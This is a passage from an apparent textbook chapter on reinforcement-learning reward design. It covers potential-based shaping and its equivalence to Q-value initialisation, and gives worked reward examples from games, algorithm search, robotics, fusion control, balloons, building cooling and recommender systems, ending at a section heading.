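An obvious repair is to charge the agent for retreating exactly what it earned for approaching. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), which is higher for states that seem more promising. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

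F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent receives it on top of the ordinary reward. Over a trajectory, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. After T steps, what remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the shaped return is G − Φ(s_0). No policy can change where the agent starts, so every policy's expected return from that state shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In a task that never ends, the factor γ^T shrinks the last term to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

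For the delivery robot, a natural potential is the negative of the number of steps to the door, which is −3 at the start and 0 at the door. The first step of the long route takes the robot to a square four steps from the door, where the potential is −4. With γ = 0.9, the two routes compare as follows.

| Route | Shaping rewards | Rewards after shaping | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
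| Three steps | 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 0.2, 0.1, 11 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| Five steps | −0.6, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | −1.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 11 | 3.12 | 6.12 |

Both returns rise by 3, so the gap between them is unchanged. But the robot now receives 0.2 for the first step of the short route and −1.6 for the first step of the long one, instead of −1 for either.

It is easy to forget that the potential must be zero in any state that ends a run. Suppose a delivery earns 8 without discounting, but a run also ends if the robot parks at a charging dock one step away, which earns −1. If the designer gives the dock a potential of 15 and leaves it there when the run ends, parking is worth 14 and a delivery is still worth 8 (before subtracting the same Φ(s_0) from both), so the robot will park.

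If the extra rewards meet this condition, a designer can safely reward even the chess subgoals that Sutton and Barto warn against. For example, the potential could be the program's lead in material, counting a queen as 9, with no discounting. Capturing the queen earns 9 at once, but the end of the game cancels the reward for whatever lead remains. A program that wins the queen but loses the game therefore finishes with a total of −1, the same as for any other loss.

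Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards that does not take this form, other than a positive rescaling, may lead to a suboptimal policy. Other bonuses can still be harmless in some tasks, as the robot's bonus of 1 showed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by identifying all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies.

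### An equivalent: the learner's starting values

Potential-based shaping looks like a compromise with the rule about what and how, but for one large family of algorithms it amounts to following that rule. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves the point for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate by a fraction of the error

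r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Adding the shaping reward and regrouping the terms gives

r + γ[Φ(s′) + max Q(s′,a′)] − [Φ(s) + Q(s,a)]

A second learner that gets no shaping reward, but whose estimates are all higher by Φ, has the same error. If it starts with that difference, the two learners make the same updates from the same experience, so the difference never changes.

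For example, on the robot's first step along the short route, a shaped learner whose estimates all start at zero earns 0.2, so its error is 0.2. An unshaped learner starts with estimates of −3 for every action in the first square and −2 for every action in the next. It earns −1, so its error is −1 + 0.9 × (−2) + 3, which is also 0.2.

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between estimates in the same state, as nearly all methods do. Φ(s) adds the same amount to the estimate for every action in a state, so it cannot affect those differences. Wiewiora therefore suggests that when the states can be listed in a table, designers should use the potentials as starting values instead of shaping. Sutton and Barto would also put such knowledge in the starting values. Wiewiora expects shaping to remain useful when the states are continuous.

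The equivalence also shows how extra rewards can slow learning. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the search take exponentially long. The first action the agent tries turns out better than it estimated, so it may keep repeating that action. Starting values above the true ones lead to a systematic search, because each action turns out worse than estimated and the agent moves on to another.

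Shaping can do the same. Suppose the delivery robot is 20 steps from the door, with the same potential and γ = 0.9. One step in the wrong direction changes the potential from −20 to −21, which gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−21) + 20 = 1.1. After the step penalty, the robot earns 0.1 for retreating. A step towards the door would earn 1.9 after the penalty, so the better move still earns more, but a robot that happens to retreat first may go on retreating for some time. This happens because the potential of −20 is far below the square's true value of about −7.3.

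Adding 10 to the potential everywhere except at the door lowers every shaping reward except the last by 1. Retreating from the twentieth square then earns −0.9 and advancing earns 0.9, as the designer would want. But within 11 steps of the door, an ordinary step towards it no longer earns a positive shaping reward.

### Where a good potential comes from

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. For the robot's short route, its values are 6.2, 8 and 10 on the three squares before the door. With these potentials, shaping makes every reward on the short route zero, while the first step of the long route earns −3.08, which equals the return the robot loses by taking the wrong turn. The robot could then learn the best policy by looking only one step ahead. However, finding these values requires solving the task first.

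In practice, designers use a rough estimate. Klassen describes two that Ng and colleagues tried. The first is for an agent that crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. The potential is the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since an attempted move makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress.

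In the second, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. If the designer guesses that the whole task takes t steps, and the agent has collected n flags, the potential is

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

so each flag raises it by a fifth of t. The state has to record the flags collected so far.

An estimate of this kind requires some insight into the task, and the guarantee sets no minimum quality for it. The guarantee also covers only the ranking of policies. If two engineers each train a robot for a week, one with shaping and one without, the optimal policy is the same for both. But if neither run finds that policy, the two robots may behave very differently, and the example of the retreating robot shows that the one trained with shaping can even perform worse.

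*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that may change the optimal policy, and that earlier reports of faster learning with potential-based rewards came mostly from grid worlds and other small systems. Designers in self-driving research also like direct bonuses, and Knox and colleagues find flaws in nearly all the published reward functions they check in that field.

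In the doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) says that added rewards should leave the optimum unchanged, be informative, meaning that they speed up learning, and be interpretable, meaning that a person can read them. Shaping with the exact value function can be informative without being interpretable, because it may add a different reward at almost every step.

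One of the thesis's methods therefore looks for an informative reward function that keeps the best policy optimal but is nonzero in only a few places. A second method revises the rewards as the learner's policy changes, since a learner that already takes the right first turn gains nothing from a bonus there and may need help further along. Devidze tests both methods on small tasks, such as a grid of rooms and a line on which the agent must pick up a key before going to the goal.

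Both methods assume a teacher that already has the optimal policy and its values. They could help pass a known solution to a new learner, for instance from a slow planning program to a small robot, but they don't help with a task nobody has solved.

### Exploration bonuses and demonstrations

An agent can also look for a sparse reward without any hint about where it is. Murphy lists several methods for this under the heading of intrinsic motivation. The simplest is an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. A common form is

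β/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state so far and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

A novelty bonus can greatly speed learning on the keypad if the agent can see how many presses the keypad has accepted. An agent that always heads for the button it has not yet tried, and remembers the presses that worked, needs at most 230 presses for the 20-press code, compared with the 2.1 million that random pressing needed. But if the keypad gives no sign until all 20 presses are in, the bonus gives the agent no guidance, because the codes, about a million of them, are all equally unfamiliar.

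Counting visits is impractical when the agent sees camera images, because the same image rarely occurs twice. Random network distillation instead trains one neural network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. Predictions are poor for unfamiliar images, so the prediction error can replace the count. A different method, Go-Explore, saves promising states and returns to them before exploring further, so the agent doesn't have to find its way back by chance.

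An exploration bonus changes the task while it lasts, because it depends on what the agent has visited and not on a fixed potential. The usual defence is that the bonus fades and leaves the original reward to determine the final policy, but it may not fade if the environment keeps producing new observations. For example, a robot that earns reward for unfamiliar images could stay in front of a screen showing random static.

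Devidze's third method combines this approach with shaping. The agent learns its own shaping rewards as it trains and adds exploration bonuses, without needing an expert. The thesis tests it on versions of the tasks with and without distractor states.

Demonstrations are useful when someone can already do the task. In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal observes that people rarely learn from scratch, and investigates how to use demonstrations to set a learner's initial Q-values and state values. By Wiewiora's result, initial state values that come from a demonstration have the same effect as a potential. Initial Q-values can also favour one action over another in the same state, which a potential over states cannot do.

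Demonstrations require somebody who knows how to perform the task, and rewarding results was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. But using a demonstration only to set the starting values doesn't change the reward function, so the agent can still discover something better than what it was shown.

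## What is rewarded in games, algorithm search and machines?

Potentials, bonuses and demonstrations help an agent find a reward that the designer has already chosen. These chosen rewards vary widely. A chess program's fits in one line, while a recent walking robot's has fourteen terms. Five features of a task explain most of the variation: whether anyone can measure success exactly, when the result becomes known, how many aims compete, what the agent must avoid, and what it needs in order to learn at all. The following table applies them to three tasks.

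| | Chess | Walking robot | Cooling a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure success exactly? | Yes, the rules define it | Speed yes, a good gait no | Energy yes, comfort only roughly |
| When does the result become known? | At the end of the game | At every step | Energy within minutes, stored heat after hours |
| How many aims compete? | One | A dozen or more | Two or three |
| What must not happen? | Nothing worse than losing | Falls and broken motors | Overheating |
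| What does the learner need? | Millions of games | Feedback before it can walk | A way to learn without risky trials |

### Winning, losing and keeping score

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, received only +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Such a sparse reward works in a board game because even random play sometimes produces a winner. AlphaZero also trained against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was, and neither side could win every game. It still needed about 44 million games to learn chess.

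A reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss treats a half-point win in Go the same as a fifty-point win. If one plan has a 99% chance of winning by half a point and another has a 95% chance of winning by 20, their expected returns are 0.98 and 0.90, so the program should choose the first plan. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie by half a point in their first game in 2017. A reward equal to the winning margin would have set a different task and favoured riskier play.

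Atari video games keep a running score, which designers can use as a fairly dense reward. But the scores have very different scales. A point in Pong counts 1, while a single event in another game can count hundreds. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) wanted one algorithm to learn 49 games with the same settings, so they clipped each change in the score to between −1 and 1. This kept the learner's updates to a similar size in every game.

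Clipping changes nothing in Pong, but it distorts the rewards in Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 10 points and four ghosts eaten in a row are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Together the ghosts are worth 3,000 points, as much as 300 pellets. After clipping, they are worth only as much as four pellets, so the agent has little reason to chase them. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) kept the original scores and had the learner rescale its targets as it trained. The agent learned to chase ghosts, but the unclipped scores made the results worse in some other games.

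### The shaped reward of OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other team's main building. The result is as exact as in chess, but it comes much later. A hero that acts 7.5 times a second takes about 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions, team OG, in two games in April 2019. Its designers added rewards for events that human players generally consider good or bad. Some of the weights were as follows.

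| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
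| Spending a second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero |

The designers added a penalty for killing an enemy because the gold and experience from a kill alone made kills too valuable. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, the hero earns 1.8 for the gold and 0.4 for the experience, minus the 0.6 penalty, for a total of 1.6. Someone who checks a reward of this kind therefore has to add up all the rewards and penalties that one event triggers.

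Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so the designers kept late events from dominating the total by multiplying every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A barracks is worth more than victory at the start of a game, but after 30 minutes the factor is 0.216. A barracks is then worth 1.3, and winning is worth almost four times as much.

The designers scored a hero's health as (x + 1 − (1−x)⁴)/2, where x is the fraction of full health remaining, and multiplied the score by 2. Falling from full health to 90% lowers the result by 0.10, while losing the last 10% lowers it by 0.44. This makes a hero more careful as it gets weaker. The designers never tuned the formula after setting it.

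Two further rules deal with the presence of other players. From each hero's reward the designers subtracted the average reward of the enemy team, so that the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. Without this rule, two teams that trained against each other could both have earned more by prolonging the game and collecting gold. The other rule, called team spirit, shares rewards within a team:

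final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1, not a trajectory. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0 it keeps all 10, with τ = 0.5 it gets 6 and the others get 1 each, and with τ = 1 all five get 2. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1, because only the team's success matters. Early in training they used a lower value so each hero received clearer feedback on its own actions.

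The designers modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantee does not apply. For instance, a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, whereas potential-based shaping would subtract the reward.

To test how much the shaping mattered, the team ran a smaller experiment with rewards only for winning and losing. They also raised γ to 0.99996, which at 7.5 steps a second gives an effective horizon of about an hour, compared with three minutes in the shaped version. The agent learned far more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. It played the opening less well but coordinated its fights better towards the end. The experiment does not show how strong an agent with the sparse reward could have become with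 the full training budget.

### One point off for each step

A designer who wants the shortest solution to a problem can give the agent a reward of −1 for each step, as the delivery robot's designer did. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) used this reward to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that much of scientific computing depends on. The usual method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes 7.

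The agent AlphaTensor searches for ways to multiply matrices by playing a single-player game. The game starts from a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication of two matrices of a given size. Each move subtracts a simple array, which corresponds to one multiplication in the finished method. When only zeros remain, the list of moves is a correct method for all matrices of that size, and the return is the negative of the number of multiplications. The designers can therefore measure success exactly without testing the method on examples.

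AlphaTensor's games have a move limit. With only the penalty of −1 per move, a game left unfinished at the limit would score the same as one that succeeded on its last move. AlphaTensor therefore receives a further penalty for an unfinished game, equal to an upper bound on the number of moves needed to clear what remains. With a limit of 100 moves, the return is −105 if the remainder needs at most 5 more moves and −130 if it needs at most 30. This difference gives the learner something to improve on before it succeeds.

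Fawzi and colleagues needed one excellent method, and it did not matter how many poor ones the agent produced on the way, so maximising the expected return was not quite what they wanted. Since the game has no randomness, they could repeat any good game exactly. They therefore scored positions in the search by an optimistic estimate of the return instead of the average.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. In ordinary arithmetic, the agent reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

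Fewer multiplications do not always save time, because a computer also has to add numbers and move them around. Fawzi and colleagues therefore added a second reward at the end of a successful game, equal to the negative of the measured running time multiplied by a coefficient. The resulting methods ran faster than Strassen's, although they used the same number of multiplications and more additions. Methods found for one type of chip did less well on another, so the second reward reflected differences in hardware that a count of multiplications leaves out.

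Others soon improved on some of these results. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer saved one more multiplication for 5 × 5 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic scorer selects among them.

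AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning, but its users face the same problem of sparse scores. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for these users, recommends adding a finer measure to separate candidates that would otherwise tie. For a program that plays matches, its example is

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

with w below 1. Suppose one program wins 3 matches with 10% of the possible points, and another wins 2 with 90%. With w = 0.5 they score 3.05 and 2.45, so the first ranks higher. With w = 2 they score 3.2 and 3.8, and the search would pursue points at the expense of wins. A single number can express a strict priority in this case because wins come in whole numbers and the second term can never add up to one. The same trick would not protect an office that wants to minimise its collision risk before anything else,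 since a risk can change by any amount, however small.

### Rewarding proofs

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, applied the step penalty to the search for mathematical proofs. Their agent, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof, and earns −1. An episode ends only when Lean accepts the proof or time runs out, so the agent cannot shorten it by giving up.

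The return is not always a plain sum. Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which the agent must prove. Hubert and colleagues count only the subgoal with the lowest return, which is the one with the longest proof. Summing the rewards over the subgoals would instead favour the proof with the fewest tactics overall. The two rules can favour different proofs, as in the following example.

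| How the goal splits | Sum over subgoals | Lowest subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of 10 and 2 tactics | −12 | −10 |
| Proofs of 7 and 7 tactics | −14 | −7 |

The sum favours the uneven split. The designers chose the minimum, which favours the even one, because it encourages the agent to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. This makes sense for an agent that has to search for proofs, since the number of possible tactic sequences grows very quickly with their length. A proof of ten tactics can be far harder to find than two proofs of seven.

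An agent can't learn from an exact reward it never earns, and very few problems existed in Lean for it to practise on. The team therefore trained a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Many were poor translations, but the agent could still learn by trying to prove or disprove them. Before reinforcement learning started, the agent had also gained some skill from about 300,000 steps of human proofs. For the hardest problems, it generated variants and trained on those first.

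At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of this extra training. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. People had to grade those proofs, so the models' success was harder to measure than AlphaProof's.

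### Correct and fast

AlphaDev searches for short sorting programs by adding one processor instruction at a time. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, rewarded it for both correctness and speed, since a reward for speed alone would favor an empty program. To measure correctness, they ran each program on test inputs and compared the results with the right answers. For three numbers, the tests could cover every possible order.

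Speed is harder to measure than correctness. For programs without branches (points where the next instruction depends on a condition), the number of instructions is a good proxy for running time, so AlphaDev's reward penalised length. AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers with 17 instructions, where the best human program used 18, and one that sorts five numbers with 42 instead of 46. An exhaustive check of roughly 10³² programs confirmed that no shorter program sorts three numbers, but such a check is not feasible for four or more.

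Length is a poor proxy for running time in programs that accept lists of different lengths, which need branches. When Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded short length, the program for up to four numbers shrank from 66 instructions to 37, a reduction of 44%. When they rewarded measured time instead, the program was only 5% faster than the human one. Timing is also noisy, because other work on the machine can slow a program down but rarely speeds it up. They therefore repeated each measurement many times on several machines and took the fifth percentile, which is near the fast end. To avoid timing every program, they trained a network to predict running time, and measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs that AlphaDev generated.

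The programs for sorting three, four and five numbers are now part of a standard C++ library, the first change to those routines in over a decade. They sort five numbers up to 70% faster. They also make sorting lists of more than 250,000 numbers about 1.7% faster, because long sorts use the short ones repeatedly.

Language models that write whole programs have also had difficulty making them both correct and fast. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), from Meta, reports that simply adding running time to a correctness reward often fails. Measurement noise, sparse rewards and unstable training overwhelm the signal, so the programs are hardly faster and may fail more often. The paper's remedy is first to improve the measurement by using larger tests and running them in a calibrated environment.

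### The fourteen terms of a walking robot

Nobody has an exact measure of good walking. An engineer can measure whether a four-legged robot moves at the commanded speed, but an agent rewarded only for speed may hop, drag its feet or shake hard enough to break its motors. Engineers therefore reward the robot for following the command and add a penalty for each unwanted behavior they know of.

*CARO* (2026) trains a four-legged robot with fourteen such terms. The two rewards for following a command have the form

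exp(−error²/σ)

which is 1 when the error is zero and falls towards 0 as it grows. The width σ determines how fast. The table below works out the reward for one invented step with σ = 0.25, a common choice. The command is to walk forward at 1 m/s without turning. The robot moves at 0.8 m/s and turns at 0.1 radians per second, and one of its feet has just landed after 0.4 seconds in the air.

| Quantity | Weight | Value | Reward | What the term prevents |
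|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to commanded speed | 1.0 | 0.852 | 0.852 | Standing still or walking at the wrong speed |
| Match to commanded turning rate | 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.480 | Veering off course |
| Vertical speed, squared | −2.0 | 0.01 | −0.020 | Hopping |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 | 0.5 | −0.025 | Rocking |
| Tilt of the body, squared | −0.2 | 0.01 | −0.002 | Leaning |
| Distance from a height of 0.36 m, squared | −1.0 | 0.0009 | −0.001 | Crouching |
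| Joint torques, squared | −0.00001 | 1,200 | −0.012 | Straining the motors |
| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 | 120,000 | −0.030 | Jerky movement |
| Change from the last action, squared | −0.01 | 0.48 | −0.005 | Trembling |
| Number of collisions | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | Bumping legs and body into things |
| Joint angle beyond its limit | −10 | 0 | 0 | Forcing a joint against its stop |
| On landing, time in the air minus 0.5 s | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.100 | Quick, shuffling steps |
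| Distance of joints from their default angles | −0.05 | 0.6 | −0.030 | Odd postures |
| Sliding speed of feet on the ground | −0.05 | 0.1 | −0.005 | Skating |
| Total | | | 1.10 | |

Most of the penalties are squared, as in the quadratic cost used in control engineering, so they barely punish small movements. The terms also depend on one another. The air-time term applies only when a foot lands, so it doesn't penalize a robot that never lifts its feet, and the penalty on sliding has to stop that robot from skating along. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) uses the same two terms for humanoids and adds a penalty for an overly wide stance and a term that keeps the soles level.

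A robot that ignored the command and stood still would earn 0.018 for speed and 0.5 for not turning, or at most 0.52. Walking imperfectly earns more, at 1.10. But if the designer multiplied every penalty by five to get a smoother gait, the same step would earn only 0.18, and standing still would earn more, even though each penalty would still describe something the designer wants to avoid. Lee warns that every term creates an incentive, and advises engineers to track each component of the reward as well as the total.

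The weights also depend on the machine. For a 270-gram four-legged robot, *Around the World* (2026) gives squared torque a weight of −10, a million times the weight in the table. Small motors produce small torques, and squaring makes them smaller still. At a weight of −10, a torque of 0.01 newton-metres gives a penalty of 0.001, the same as a torque of 10 newton-metres at the weight in the table.

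Even the meaning of σ varies. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) and *FT-WBC* (2026) both divide the squared error by σ², but the first sets σ = 0.5 and so divides by 0.25, while the second sets σ = 0.25 and divides by 0.0625. For a speed error of 0.2 m/s, the rewards are 0.85 and 0.53 respectively. An engineer who copied "σ = 0.25" from the second formula into the first would make the task much stricter without noticing. With the width of 0.005 in *Around the World*, the reward for the same error would be 0.0003. Such a narrow reward requires precision, but it gives an untrained agent far from the commanded speed almost no guidance.

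Designers can also combine aims without adding all the rewards together. *SSR* (2026) sorts the reward terms for a humanoid into three groups, for locomotion, footholds and style. It trains a separate value estimate for each group and weights the resulting advantages by 1.0, 0.25 and 0.2. A designer can then change how much style counts overall without retuning each style term.

Falls need separate treatment because they end the episode. For one humanoid, *Bridging the Gap* sets a termination penalty of 200, compared with a reward of 3 per step for tracking speed and turning perfectly. A fall cancels the reward from about 67 such steps. The penalty also removes any incentive to fall early to escape the other penalties.

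A learner can need different rewards at different stages of training. An untrained robot flails, and heavy penalties for flailing may teach it to do nothing. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) therefore starts the penalties that regularise movement at zero and raises them steadily over the first 10,000 training steps, so that the robot learns to move before it learns to move well.

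The right reward weights also depend on the learning algorithm. *FastTD3* (2025) trained humanoids on the same reward with its own algorithm, also called FastTD3, and with the widely used PPO, and got noticeably different gaits. Stronger penalties made FastTD3's gait smoother, but with those penalties PPO trained slowly and produced a robot that walked slowly. The designers were using the reward function both to describe the task and to correct for how each algorithm searches.

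A reward function does not always need many terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) kept only the essential ones and trained a full humanoid to walk on rough ground and withstand pushes in 15 minutes on one graphics card. Training this fast lets an engineer change the terms' weights and see the result within minutes, which matters when nobody can calculate the right weights in advance.

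### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, in the hope of producing energy by nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in a simulator and then ran it on a tokamak in Lausanne. The policy sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

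The aims are easy to state as numbers, such as the plasma's current, position and boundary shape, but they all have to be right at once. The designers turned each error into a score between 0 and 1 and combined the scores in a way that can give the worst one extra weight. Suppose the current and position each score 1 but the shape scores 0.1. The plain average is 0.7, which is fairly high despite the bad shape. Weighting each score x in proportion to e^(−5x) lowers the average to 0.12, and the policy then gains much more by improving the shape than by improving anything else. If the plasma leaves the safe operating range, the episode ends with a large negative reward.

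In one demonstration, the policy kept the plasma boundary within 0.8 cm of its target on average and the current within 0.6%. Tracey, Michi and colleagues improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), partly by making the scores stricter so that a moderate error no longer received almost full reward.

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward for high plasma pressure, which is good for fusion but can trigger an instability that ends the experiment. The reward equals a measure of the pressure as long as the predicted risk of instability stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, the reward is negative and falls as the risk rises. High pressure therefore can't make up for crossing the threshold on that step, whereas with a weighted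 sum of pressure and risk, a high enough pressure always could.

### Keeping a balloon in place

Project Loon used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines, so they could steer only by rising or sinking to find a wind that blew the right way. To sink, a balloon pumped air in, which used battery power. The task metric was the share of time a balloon spent within 50 km of a ground station.

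Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, gave the agent a reward of 1 for each step inside the 50 km circle. Just outside, the reward dropped to 0.4, and it halved with every further 100 km, so a balloon 150 km from the station earned 0.2. The metric alone would have given zero everywhere outside the circle, and a balloon 300 km away would have earned nothing for moving closer. Without the sudden drop at the edge, a balloon could have hovered at 55 km for nearly full reward while scoring zero on the metric.

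The designers accounted for power use by multiplying the reward by a factor below 1 when the balloon used scarce energy to sink. This penalty shrinks with the reward, which is already small far from the station, so a distant balloon loses little reward by using its battery to get back.

In a 39-day test over the Pacific, the learned controller stayed within range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the conventional controller it was meant to replace. The learned controller also used less power. The test measured time within range rather than the training reward, so the result does not depend on how well the designers chose 0.4 or 100 km.

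### Cooling buildings and data centres

An office building has two main aims, to save energy and to keep people comfortable. A typical reward subtracts both from zero:

r = −(energy cost) − λ × (degrees outside the comfortable range)

The weight λ sets the penalty for discomfort. Suppose that letting the building get 2 degrees too warm for an hour reduces the energy cost by 6 units. With λ = 2 the discomfort penalty is 4, so the agent lets the building warm up. With λ = 4 the penalty is 8, so the agent keeps cooling. The designer can measure the energy in the first term but has to guess λ in the second. If the penalty also applies at night, the agent will cool empty rooms.

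Overheating can damage equipment in a data centre, so engineers usually prefer a fixed temperature limit to a penalty in the reward. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that minimises a cooling plant's energy use subject to constraints. The agent predicts the effects of possible settings, discards those that would break a limit and chooses among the rest. This keeps the reward simple and lets the building's operators change a limit without retraining the agent on a new reward.

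The agent cannot repeatedly overheat a real building in order to learn, so it has to learn largely from records of past operation. In live tests at two commercial sites, it cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. In 2018, DeepMind had reported savings of around 30% for a related system in Google's own data centres. The figures are hard to compare because savings depend on how well the plant ran before and on the weather during the test.

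The discount factor matters here because buildings store heat. Cooling a building before dawn, when electricity is cheap, costs money immediately but saves money in the afternoon. With a decision every five minutes, γ = 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 50 minutes, and the agent will rarely cool in advance. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is more than eight hours, long enough for the afternoon's savings to affect the agent's decisions.

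## What is rewarded in recommendation, medicine and finance?

In recommendation, medicine and finance, designers have to guess how much different outcomes matter, and these guesses shape most of the reward. A listener's satisfaction with a music service shows only over months, and few listeners ever say what they want from it. A hospital finds out whether a patient survived only after dozens of treatment decisions, and survival is a poor measure of how well the patient recovered. A trader sees profits immediately but may be unable to say how much risk they are worth. Designers therefore reward something they can measure early that tends to accompany the outcome they care about.

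### Clicks, watch time and return visits

The simplest reward for a recommender system is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It arrives within seconds, but it doesn't show whether the user liked the content they opened. YouTube switched from views to watch time in 2012 because rewarding views had favoured videos with misleading titles and thumbnails.

Many platforms now combine several signals. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video service whose reward is a weighted sum of play time, how much of the video the user played, likes, comments and shares. Suppose the weights are 0.01 per second watched and 0.5 for finishing. The bonus for finishing then favours short clips, because a user who finishes a 15-second clip produces a reward of 0.65, while one who watches the first minute of a ten-minute documentary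 produces 0.60.

The service's designers set the weights by studying how each kind of feedback relates to the time users later spend in the app. This is better than guessing, but it relies on a correlation. If people who share videos are simply heavy users already, getting others to share will not make them stay. Time in the app is also a stand-in for satisfaction.

*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) proposes rewards based on signals that take longer to appear, such as how far a user scrolls and how soon the user comes back. A reward for scrolling can favor worse recommendations, because a user who finds the right article at the top and leaves happy produces less reward than one who scrolls past forty items looking for it. A reward for coming back avoids this problem, but it arrives after many recommendations, so it is hard to determine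 which of them brought the user back.

*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models the conflict between quick and lasting engagement with two kinds of content. "Chocolate" is appealing at first but lowers engagement over time, while "Kale" is less appealing at first but raises it. The model is stylised and is not a finding about real users, but it shows how a short test can mislead. Suppose a feed of Chocolate holds a user for 60 minutes on the first day and 1% less on each later day, while a feed of Kale holds the user for 50 minutes every day. A short test would favour Chocolate, even though Kale would eventually hold the user for more time in total.

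| Length of test | Chocolate, total minutes | Kale, total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 788 | 700 |
| 180 days | 5,017 | 9,000 |

Chocolate would win a two-week experiment. An agent with a daily discount factor below about 0.952 would also choose it, even if it knew exactly how engagement would decline.

### Predicting satisfaction before it arrives

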